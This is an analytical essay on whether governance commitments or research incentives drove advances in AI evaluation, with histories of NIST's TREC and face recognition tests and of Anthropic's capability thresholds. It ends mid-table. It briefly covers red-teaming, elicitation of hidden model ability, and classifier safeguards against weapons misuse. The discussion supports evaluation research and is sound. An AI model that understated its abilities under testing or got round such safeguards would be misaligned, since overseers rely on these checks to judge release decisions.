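# Whether governance demand or research incentives drove advances in AI evaluation methods

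## The question and how a cause could be shown

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Benchmarking goes back to the 1980s, and for most of its history a bad score had little consequence for a system's makers beyond a lower ranking. Since 2023, several AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or to hold a model back, if testing finds that it has certain dangerous abilities, and the European Union, California and New York have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Some test results can now influence whether and how a company releases a model. Whether this use has improved the tests is a causal question, and it matters for policy because one of the main arguments for relying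 on immature tests is that doing so will improve them.

### The bet and the rival account

Dangerous capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into a company's network. Their defenders mostly concede that the methods are immature. Holden Karnofsky (2024) starts from that concession in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can ask for trials that measure health outcomes chosen in advance. For AI-assisted weapons building, there were no past incidents to count, and nobody could study the future systems that caused the worry. Research alone might need decades to fill the gap, as it did in other industries. AI companies release products early, see what goes wrong and fix it. Karnofsky wants them to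 manage risk in the same way, by publishing rough commitments, trying to keep them, noticing where they fail and revising them. He thinks that doing this imperfectly could be "the fastest way to gather data" and so to reach the point where rigorous research is possible.

Karnofsky has a stake in this. He discloses in the essay that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the kind of policy the essay defends. He later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. None of that makes his argument wrong, but evidence for it from people with less to gain would help.

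The promises he has in mind are if-then commitments, which Karnofsky describes in an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer commits to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. Each threshold should be based on a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document of thresholds and safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

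The primer also describes a mechanism, which is the most testable part of the bet. Karnofsky argues that a commitment gives the people who design evaluations "a clear, action-relevant goal". They have to find out whether a model is near a particular line, so they can build a resource-intensive test that answers this fairly directly and simpler tests that approximate it. They also have two specific errors to avoid. A model may look harmless only because the testers did not try hard enough, so they need good elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompts or further training before scoring it. Or it may look dangerous only because it has memorised the answers, so they need to guard against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. If the mechanism works, evaluations should improve in these areas. So far the results are mixed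 at best. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy after two and a half years, it conceded that evaluation science still could not settle whether some models had passed a threshold.

The rival account holds that research and commerce supply the methods and that lawmakers and policy teams borrow them. Some of the support for it comes, oddly, from inside a government body. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research service. They conclude that cultural, commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmarking, often at the expense of wider social concerns, and they list the places where the EU's AI Act nonetheless leans on benchmarks, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The commercial pressure is not small. They cite an estimate that OpenAI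 spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. (That is money spent on a score, though, and a company can want a high score very much without wanting a better test.)

Benchmarks published at conferences further support the view that research incentives drove the advances, but they also show where that view is weak. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. People who want to publish evidently produce many tests, although conference papers cannot show how much companies and governments build and keep private. But the paper also found that only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to measure. If the incentive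 to publish were enough to produce good methods, this basic work would probably not have gone undone for so long. A defender of the governance account would say that governance can make a difference here.

### Whose demand, and whose motives

Governance demand here means the need for test results that can settle a decision under a law, a public commitment or a government programme. Binding law is the clearest form, because a statute requires developers to evaluate their systems and a regulator can punish those that do not. Only concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary commitment, and the company can rewrite it. Governments also create demand when they test or buy AI systems, since an agency choosing between two products needs a trustworthy comparison whether or not any law covers them.

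Governance demand can also take the form of anticipating future law. In the 2024 primer, Karnofsky sketched a timeline in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and audits would follow, and lawmakers would then base regulations on what had proved practical. A company that expected roughly this sequence had a reason to build tests long before any law required them, if only to influence what the law would require. This form of demand is awkward to assess because it leaves few traces and a defender of the bet can invoke it to explain nearly any test.

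Research incentives, by contrast, are the rewards of publication, better products and better models that lead people to build tests without any rule requiring them. These incentives favor somewhat different tests. An academic wants a benchmark that other people will cite. A product team wants to know whether customers will be happier with the new version. A team training a large model wants a test hard enough to show whether this month's model is better than last month's.

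Risk-motivated research needs its own category, because counting it under either governance demand or research incentives would decide the question by definition. Some people build evaluations because they are worried about AI dangers, often with donors' money, and would do so even if no commitment or statute were expected. Defenders of the governance explanation are tempted to claim this work because the same people often go on to advise on policy, while sceptics are tempted to class it as ordinary research.

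*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes who tests AI and for what purpose. The researchers annotated more than 125 papers and sorted them into six paradigms with different aims and practices. A few papers belong to more than one.

| Paradigm | What its users mostly want | Typical evaluators | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | To compare systems on standard tasks | Researchers | 72 |
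| Exploratory | To test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Researchers | 18 |
| Construct-oriented | To measure underlying abilities, often with methods from psychology | Researchers | 15 |
| Evals | Assurance about safety, or an understanding of unsafe behaviour | Researchers and deployers | 13 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Guarantees of reliable operation, as for self-driving cars | None singled out | 10 |
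| Real-world impact | To learn what AI does to people's work, often through trials | None singled out | 4 |

Burden and colleagues picked papers for variety, so their counts don't show how common each tradition is. Still, they define three kinds of evaluator (researchers, deployers and regulators), and regulators are the typical evaluators in none of the six traditions. They sort people by motive, not employer, so someone at a company or a regulator who tests a model for scientific understanding counts as a researcher. That seems right, and it makes a government affiliation on a paper weak evidence of governance demand. They say the "evals" tradition, which includes dangerous capability tests, grew up largely in response to the risks of language models. They point to 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful output. The first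 frontier safety policies came out in late 2023, so the tradition is older than those commitments and seems to have started as risk-motivated research, though this doesn't show how the commitments affected it later.

### What would count as an advance

New evaluations appear often, but most are not advances in method. A method can improve in several ways, and improving in one does not always mean improving in the others.

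A test can improve in validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. Bean and colleagues use the psychologists' term, construct validity, and divide it into parts: whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability (content validity), whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity), and whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar things and only with those (convergent and discriminant validity). A test can also improve in reliability, which means getting consistent results from the same system. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) count evaluation as a science only if it is valid and reliable, its results carry over to other settings, and people keep refining its instruments. A test can also become more realistic. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean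 and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Difficulty matters too, and it wears out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the power of a single test item to separate the leading models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best current models, and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has become predictable, through contamination or because developers have tuned their models to that kind of question. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability match. An item that every leading model gets right is uninformative, and so is one that they all fail. As $c$ rises, the easy items stop contributing, until the benchmark reaches saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Esposito and Zhang call the weighted sum of $d$ over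 all items the benchmark's "validity", which is a narrower thing than construct validity. A test could separate models beautifully and still measure something other than what its name promises.

Their model also gives a reason to doubt that private incentives are enough. Suppose a benchmark of validity $B$ is worth $V(B)$ to society, and its producer receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of that value. The producer then chooses its investment $I$ to maximise $\alpha V(B) - C(I)$, where $C$ is the cost. Because $\alpha$ is assumed to be less than one, the producer invests less in validity than would be best for society. This is the standard public-goods argument. It does not follow that a safety policy or a law would make up the difference, and Esposito and Zhang warn that higher stakes on a score give people more reason to capture the design of the test. GovAI reports a related problem, which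 Anthropic gave as one justification for its 2026 revision: under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed would have been so burdensome that the company had a reason not to declare it.

The two accounts differ most on the last of these, usefulness for a decision. A leaderboard needs a fair ranking, but someone deciding whether to release a model has little use for one. They need to know whether the model is on the safe side of a threshold and how wrong that judgment could be. A test could get much better at informing this decision without becoming harder or more publishable, and it is hard to see who would fund that improvement if nobody had to make the decision.

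### What economists learned from the same argument

Economists have debated a version of this question since the 1960s. The demand-pull camp holds that innovators respond to what buyers want, while the technology-push camp holds that science opens up possibilities and uses follow. By the 1970s, a series of studies of individual firms seemed to have settled the debate in favour of demand.

Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reexamined those studies and judged many of their conclusions invalid. Their main complaint was that most of the studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included influences that belonged elsewhere. A definition that broad can explain any innovation, because every innovation meets some want. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, describe an example, a 1969 study by Myers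 and Marquis. Market factors came first in 45% of the successful innovations it examined, manufacturing factors in 30% and technical opportunities in 21%. Myers and Marquis concluded that three quarters were responses to demand, but that total counts needs inside the factory as demand. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand and supply both mattered, but they wanted a demonstrable shift in the demand curve facing the firm as evidence that demand had caused an innovation.

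"Governance demand" can be defined just as loosely in AI evaluation. Nearly any test of a language model is relevant to someone who wants to know whether AI is safe, and if that wish counts as governance demand, then governance caused nearly every test. The equivalent of a shift in the demand curve would be a particular law, commitment or programme, with a date, that made someone need a result they had not needed before.

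Chidamber and Kon compared eight studies from the demand-pull and technology-push camps and concluded that the way researchers set up the question largely determined the answer. Studies of single projects over short periods tended to find that demand drove innovation. A history of high-fructose corn syrup covering 1932 to 1972 traced its origin to medical research on cell metabolism, unrelated to sweeteners. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, analyzed sales and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, and found support for push and none for pull as a driver of growth and innovation. That result is hard to apply to AI evaluations, which mostly have no patents and no price, but the warnings about method are more applicable.

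### Four questions, and what is wrong with each

Nobody can observe how AI evaluation methods would have developed in 2023 without the safety policies. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that questions of this kind are hard to study empirically because they are counterfactual. They instead simulated how model developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media react to one another, and they offer the results only as hypotheses. The alternative is to ask the same questions about each of a set of real cases.

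Builders' stated reasons for developing a method are better evidence if they were written down before anyone knew how it would turn out, because hindsight colours later recollections. But a stated motive can be public relations. A company may call a test a safety measure when it wanted the test for its product anyway, and Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks track general capability so closely that critics speak of "safetywashing". Conversely, a researcher who cares mainly about a safety policy may present the work as one more hard benchmark to persuade conference reviewers. Even honest, well-informed people disagree about origins. Chidamber and Kon quote a 1972 study of British innovations in which its researchers gave one another the same sets of facts, asked where each idea had come from, and got different answers.

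One kind of evidence is who paid for the work, because funding is harder to fake than motives and matters more as testing gets more expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones. Researchers could run older language tests on a laptop. But a single paper often has many kinds of funder, so no single motive can be inferred from its funding. The acknowledgements of *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of benchmark validity, list Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both donors to work on AI risk, along with the US National Science Foundation, Mastercard, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government money can also be general science funding that isn't tied to any decision.

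A rule cannot have caused a method that existed before it, unless the method's builders anticipated the rule. If the method came later, the order by itself still proves little. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of AI safety benchmarks in which roughly 46% dated from 2023. That was the year of the first frontier safety policies and also the first full year in which the public had ChatGPT, so the timing fits both accounts equally well. Lags make timing even harder to interpret. One review that Chidamber and Kon discuss put the gap between the information that sparks an innovation and its use at eight to fifteen years, which is longer than frontier safety policies have existed.

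Independent parallel work, in which people without a stake in governance make the same improvement at about the same time, is probably the most informative of the four kinds of evidence, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without governance demand. But the work has to be independent, which is harder to be sure of in a small field. For example, Bean and colleagues' review of conference benchmarks lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, among its affiliations. A lack of parallel work is also ambiguous, since a group that sees someone else's test coming may drop its own.

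Parallel work also bears on only one meaning of "cause". A rule may bring a method into existence, as when American air pollution rules led manufacturers to introduce catalytic converters (Hamilton Project, 2019). A rule may also redirect existing effort. Weidinger and colleagues describe how car safety work began with drivers' mistakes, turned to the crashworthiness of the car as seatbelt rules came in, and in Europe later took in pedestrians and cyclists. Or a rule may spread a technology without improving it much. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of highly cited wind-power patents fell steeply just as government policy was creating a market worth billions of dollars. He attributes this partly to the industry having settled on one design and partly to inventors' doubts that the policies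 would last long enough to make several years of work worthwhile. If similar doubts affect evaluation research, commitments that a company can revise whenever it likes may do little to encourage new methods.

The remaining possibility is that governance demand made advances come sooner, which is what Karnofsky claims. He says that without that demand, research might take decades to produce good evaluations. The rival account is usually that researchers would have built them anyway. Both could be true of the same method. If an academic group independently arrived at the method three years later, that would show that governance was not necessary for it, but would not refute Karnofsky's claim, since three years is a long time in AI.

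## Government tests of text search and face recognition, from 1992

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran public tests of AI systems long before it took up language models. Two of its long-running programmes show how government use can affect a test. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has compared search engines since 1992. The Face Recognition Vendor Tests began in 2000 and gained a legal purpose after the attacks of September 2001, when Congress wanted machines to check the identity of people arriving at the border.

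### A British method and American money

TREC's method descends from experiments at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon tested which way of indexing documents worked best. He built what researchers now call a test collection: a set of documents, a set of questions, and an answer key listing the documents that each question should turn up. Ellen Voorhees, who manages TREC, says in NIST's *Seek and You Will (Probably) Find* that the original had 1,400 abstracts of scientific articles and 225 questions from library patrons, and that graduate students went through the abstracts to make the key. Other academic groups took up the idea in the 1960s, and *TREC*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the NIST programme as a modern version of Cranfield.

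By 1990 the method had stalled. Somebody had to check every document against every question, so collections stayed small, and the largest in common use held about 12,000 documents. Research groups also scored their systems in incompatible ways. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned from the contract research organisation RTI International, reports that in the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a leading search researcher at Cornell, lobbied the database company DIALOG to adopt his techniques. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had evaluated them on large collections.

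Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen, two researchers in Britain, had proposed a remedy in 1975. They wanted to build a large "ideal" test collection and make its answer key with a shortcut called pooling, but they never got the funding.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eventually provided the money. It had started a programme called TIPSTER to improve text-processing software and needed a way to evaluate the results. The programme's director asked Donna Harman, a search researcher at NIST, to build a test collection. She assembled about 750,000 documents, then proposed opening the collection to everyone and holding a competition. About 25 organisations took part in the first competition, in 1992.

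### How pooling works

Each year the organisers choose a set of documents and write topics, which are statements of what a user wants to find. Participants run their own systems, rank the documents for each topic and send the ranked lists to NIST. NIST takes the top results from each list, usually the first 100, and merges them into one pool per topic. Human judges (for many tasks, former intelligence analysts) read everything in the pool and mark each document as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. A common program then scores every list, mostly with measures built from two fractions:

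$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents retrieved}}{\text{all documents retrieved}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents retrieved}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, search a thousand documents for one topic, and the judges pool the top three results from each. The nine results overlap, so the pool contains only six documents, numbered 1 to 6. The judges read those six and find documents 1, 2, 4 and 5 relevant.

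| System | Top three results | Relevant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| D (a year later) | 2, 7, 4 | 2, 4 | 2/3 | 2/4 |

The judges have read six documents instead of a thousand. System D did not take part, but its makers can still score it with the same key, which is why test collections are so useful to researchers. The last row also shows the method's weakness. Nobody judged document 7, so D gets no credit for it even if it was exactly what the user wanted. Pooling works best when many different systems contribute, because another system will probably find a relevant document that one misses. At real scale, 25 lists of 100 documents give judges at most 2,500 to read per topic, a third of one percent of Harman's collection. The *Communications* overview reports that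 the approach began to work less well on collections of millions of web pages.

Voorhees argues that no single organisation could have built a collection of comparable quality, because it would have lacked the variety of results. She also thinks it mattered that NIST had no search technology of its own to favour. These are good arguments for a neutral host, but weaker evidence of governance demand. TIPSTER's need for results prompted the first collection, but no law or purchase depended on who won at TREC. The government acted mostly as a research sponsor with an interest in better search. According to Rowe and colleagues, NIST put in $11.2 million between 1991 and 2009, DARPA $5.9 million, and other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, $10.1 million.

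Research incentives had led to the test collection, the scoring measures and a plan for scaling up, but the plan went unfunded for about 15 years. Rowe and colleagues found no evidence that anyone else was working on the problem in the early 1990s. A few researchers had large private collections, such as one of legal documents at the University of Massachusetts, but outsiders could not verify results on them.

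### What TREC was worth

Search got better over the first eight TRECs. Salton's old group kept a frozen copy of the system it entered each year and later ran every copy on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. Easier tests therefore can't explain the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it would have happened without TREC.

Rowe and colleagues tried to estimate that. They interviewed researchers and then ran a web survey, advertised through the mailing lists of TREC and the main academic society for search research. Of the 404 respondents, they used the 93 who said they worked for American organisations. All but two of those had used TREC's test collections, and Rowe and colleagues concede that the sample was somewhat biased towards people who had benefited from TREC.

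Respondents estimated how much faster a 2009 search engine, running on a 1999 computer and searching the 1999 web, would meet a user's need than a 1999 engine, and what share of the gain TREC made possible. Their average answers were 215% and 32%. Based on the second figure, NIST's *Information Retrieval Research Conference Adds Tracks on Health Records, Crowd-sourcing and Micro-blogging* (2011) states that TREC-related improvements were responsible for about a third of the decade's advances in web search.

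That claim is much firmer than the study's evidence justifies. The 32% is an average of guesses about a quantity that nobody had measured, and nearly all the people guessing used TREC. Rowe and colleagues call it highly subjective and leave it out of their monetary estimate. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist and an admirer of TREC, also told them that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections did not keep up with the companies' own. Those years make up most of the decade in question.

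The monetary estimate comes from a separate exercise, a kind of bidding game. Respondents had to say whether TREC had contributed at least a certain value to their organisation's research, and the figure then rose or fell with their answers. The survey software calculated it as

$$Y = (M + N R V P)\,X$$

where $M$ is the fee for joining a consortium that supplies language data ($20,000 for universities, $200,000 for companies), $N$ is the number of search researchers in the organisation, $R$ is the share of them the respondent could speak for, $V$ is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and $X$ is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. The share $P$ started at 50% and moved up or down. For a company with ten researchers and five years of use, whose respondent could speak for all ten, the opening question would have been whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7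 million.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that an opening figure like that can pull answers towards it. Respondents' answers added up to $105 million in benefits, against costs of about $30 million. After discounting, the return was $3.35 per dollar, or $5.07 if organisations that didn't respond benefited in proportion to their research spending. A 2016 speech, NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, rounded this to $3 to $5. The low end leaves out the organisations that didn't respond and the high end includes them, so the range is not a margin of error.

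The larger problem is that Rowe and colleagues assumed no programme like TREC would have existed at any point up to 2009 without NIST, although their own interviews suggested that another agency, American or foreign, might eventually have created one. Only about $13 million of the $105 million in reported benefits dates from before 1997, so if someone else had started an equivalent programme that year, much of the rest could not be credited to TREC. The study is decent evidence that researchers valued TREC and that it was worth the money, but I would trust it very little as a measure of what would have happened without TREC.

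A story in one of the study's footnotes is more persuasive than the averages. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for someone who knew about search. Colleagues pointed him to a formula that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC, and Brewer used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine. One anecdote can't establish a rate of return, but this one shows how the programme contributed to a product.

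### Face recognition under a legal mandate

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 ordered the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, working through NIST, to "develop and certify a technology standard" for verifying the identity of people who apply for a US visa or arrive with one, according to the text in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013). Congress originally allowed two years. The Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act of May 2002 shortened this to 15 months and added a reference to biometric identifiers, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints customs law. Another provision, on the government's legal database GovInfo, required biometric equipment at every port of entry by October 2005, with readers that standards organisations had found to be "highly accurate". NIST's list of its statutory mandates included estimating the accuracy of different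 biometrics for a report to Congress.

Congress asked for a standard and for accuracy figures, and the government was about to buy a great deal of equipment. NIST could already build on FERET, a series of face recognition evaluations that DARPA sponsored in the 1990s, with images of about 1,200 people. The first vendor test used those images in 2000.

The mandate led to much larger tests. NIST (2002) told Congress that it could not certify a biometric with confidence on fewer than 100,000 images, and that the largest face collection in earlier tests had contained 1,200 faces. The State Department supplied photographs from its archive of Mexican visa applications. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) describes how ten companies ran their systems under government supervision at a naval base in Virginia. Eight of them took the largest test, which used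 121,589 of the visa images, showing 37,437 people. The organisers had withheld the images from all participants before the test, to make it fair and to measure general ability instead of a company's skill at tuning its system to a known set of pictures.

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more legitimate users. A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off, so Phillips and colleagues reported the share of legitimate users a system accepted when it let in a stated share of impostors. The leading systems accepted 90% of legitimate users when they let in 1% of impostors, and 82% when they let in 0.1%. With photographs taken outdoors, the best system accepted only about half of legitimate users when it let in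 1% of impostors.

Phillips and colleagues also answered questions that a border agency would ask and a leaderboard could ignore. Performance fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs. When a system had to pick the right person out of a database, the best one succeeded 85% of the time with 800 people and 73% with 37,437. On a watch list of 25 people it detected and identified 77% of those who were on the list, but lengthening the list to 3,000 brought this down to 56%. (They still warned that the test was not a "buyer's guide", since an agency would have to try a system under its own conditions.)

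NIST drew on these results in February 2003, when it recommended at least two fingerprints for identifying visa applicants, and a combination of face and fingerprints for checking visa holders at the border. NIST's later testimony to Congress, *Ensuring the Security of America's Borders through the Use of Biometric Passports*, explained the preference for fingerprints: two fingerprints verified 99.6% of legitimate travellers, while the best face system of 2002 verified 90%.

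Because of the legal deadline, however, NIST limited its first certification tests to established technologies with large existing databases. This excluded iris recognition, even though NIST thought it promising. A research programme without a deadline could have collected the missing data first.

### What the 2019 report added

Phillips and colleagues were the first in these tests to break results down by age and sex, and they found that the systems recognised older people more easily than younger ones. Grother (2004), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report*, added that the Chinese people in the collection were markedly easier to recognise than the rest. A much larger study of demographic differences came 15 years later, after outsiders had pressed the issue. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) name a Georgetown University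 report on police use of face recognition and several recent academic studies as their motivation, and do not cite a new statute.

The test covered 189 mostly commercial algorithms and used 18.27 million government images of 8.49 million people. False positives, where a system mistakes one person for another, differed most between demographic groups. Their rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas the rates of false negatives, where a system fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three. In high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces.

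Academic researchers had found part of this independently. A group at the Florida Institute of Technology, for example, had tested four algorithms and found more false positives among African Americans than among white people. Grother and colleagues added breadth, the first results for systems that search a whole database, and a stricter way of reporting. Nearly all working systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Suppose that at this threshold a system accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one group and one in 100 from another. A researcher who adjusts the threshold for each group until both rates are equal, and then compares false negatives, will never report the hundredfold gap. Grother and colleagues say that most academic studies compare groups this way. Because a border officer can't adjust the threshold for each group, they reported both false positives and false negatives at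 a fixed threshold.

### Which features came from official use

Official use contributed most clearly by supplying data. Other agencies had already collected visa, border and police photographs of millions of people for their own work, so NIST could assemble test data that no university or company could have. Legal necessity also explains the jump in scale in 2002 better than scientific curiosity does, since NIST justified its minimum of 100,000 images by the confidence it needed to certify a technology.

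The practice of withholding test data has a more mixed origin. DARPA-funded contests in extracting information from military messages were already giving participants fresh test material in the late 1980s, and TREC withholds its search topics until shortly before participants' results are due. No law was needed for either practice. TREC publishes its collections afterwards because researchers gain from reusing them, but much of the data behind NIST's border tests stayed restricted. Unlike researchers hoping for citations, buyers have a reason to keep the questions secret, because they want to use them to test next year's products.

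Reporting errors at a fixed operating point also began before the mandate. NIST's 2002 appendix compares its results with a figure from the 2000 vendor test, 80% verification at a 1% false alarm rate. The prospect of official use is still a plausible reason for the practice. TREC's users look through a ranked list and stop when they like, so an average over many cut-offs suits them well enough. At a border, someone has to set a single threshold, so they need to know the rates of both false alarms and missed matches at that threshold.

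## Capability thresholds tied to threat models

A border agency can set the cut-off for its face recognition system from measured error rates. The AI companies that began writing safety policies in 2023 had no such figures for the disasters they feared, so they had to describe how a disaster might happen and develop a test from that description. This way of setting a cut-off, more than any other recent change in AI evaluation, looks like something only governance use could have produced.

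### Building a threshold

Designers start with a threat model. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The designers then look for the step at which such people usually fail. If they fail because they lack practical know-how that a scientist normally picks up from an experienced colleague, for example, the ability to worry about is supplying that know-how to anyone who asks.

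Anthropic explains this reasoning more fully in a second threshold, for new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It concerns AI that could replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. With such a model, a well-resourced team (Anthropic suggests millions of dollars and some recent PhDs) could do work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had only the AI models of 2023.

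Nobody can test either ability by letting someone build a weapon, so the designers need a proxy. They can write questions about laboratory problems, which are easy enough to run on every new model, or they can watch novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI. Each proxy depends on an assumption that may be false. For example, a model that answers written questions well could still guide someone poorly through laboratory work.

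Then someone has to choose the result that triggers the safeguards. It should lie below the level of real concern, because models improve between one round of tests and the next, and because testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do. In its first policy Anthropic put a number on this margin, a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a model would acquire the dangerous ability at effective compute $T$, the alarm goes off at $T/b$, and the company tests again whenever effective compute has grown by a factor of $r$. A model that only just avoided the alarm will have its next test at about

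$$\frac{r}{b}\,T$$

With a buffer of $b = 6$ and a test after every fourfold increase, the figure is $0.67\,T$, still below the dangerous level. If the increase between tests, $r$, were larger than $b$, a model could pass the dangerous level before the next test. This calculation depends on the designers being able to predict how test results will change as models grow.

The last component is the safeguard. For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the defences, and security controls. The current policy sets no trigger score for either weapons threshold, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model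 has passed one.

### Where the idea came from

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including helping people acquire weapons, and proposed that developers test for them and use the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. They did not specify what level of any capability would be too dangerous.

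METR, then called ARC Evals, worked with Karnofsky that year on a proposal that filled this gap by having each developer name the limit in advance. Karnofsky later recalled that there was already plenty of interest in testing for dangerous capabilities, and that one hope for the new policies was to get people to tie those capabilities to threat models.

Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023. As GovAI describes it, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under it, OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four areas and could release only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI later repaired an academic coding test for use under the framework. Google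 DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework and called its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic takes some credit for both frameworks. It may be right, but people from all three companies had written the Shevlane paper together, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably already thinking along these lines.

The argument that only governance could have produced such thresholds rests on the difference between ranking models and making a decision about one. People can rank models without saying whom they are worried about or how much help from a model would make a difference, but they have to say both to set a threshold for adding safeguards.

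Other industries matched safeguards to hazards long before AI companies did. Biology laboratories work at four biosafety levels, which match containment to the hazard of the organism, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (the "ASL" in ASL-3) loosely on them. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged drawing on risk management in "other high-consequence industries". In the changelog for that version, it also credited the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

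So the companies borrowed the general form from elsewhere, but they could not borrow the measurement. A biosafety officer usually deals with an organism whose effects on people are already known, whereas an AI developer has to discover what its new model can do and then judge whether that would matter to a particular kind of attacker. The method for getting from a threat model to an obstacle the attacker faces, and then to a test that stands in for that obstacle, had to be largely new, at least for AI.

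A sceptic could also say that the demand was not really external, since the people who pitched the commitments were the same people who wanted better tests, and many of them would have worked on AI risk anyway. This makes thresholds look partly like risk-motivated research. Still, the Shevlane paper roughly indicates what this community produced before any company had made a commitment. It listed capabilities and proposed using them in decisions, but it set no thresholds. Those appeared four months later, when a company had to write down what it would do. This favours the governance account, though only modestly, because the paper was already aimed at such decisions.

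### What the revisions did to the tests

Anthropic has changed its policy eight times, and version 3.4 was still current in Anthropic's list of versions in early December 2026. The revisions that bear on thresholds and tests are these:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Preset tests, a sixfold buffer, and a new round of tests at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written case that the model is far enough from each threshold, in place of preset tests and the buffer; a new threshold for AI research; six months between rounds |
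| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, for help to moderately resourced state programmes; two levels for AI research instead of one |
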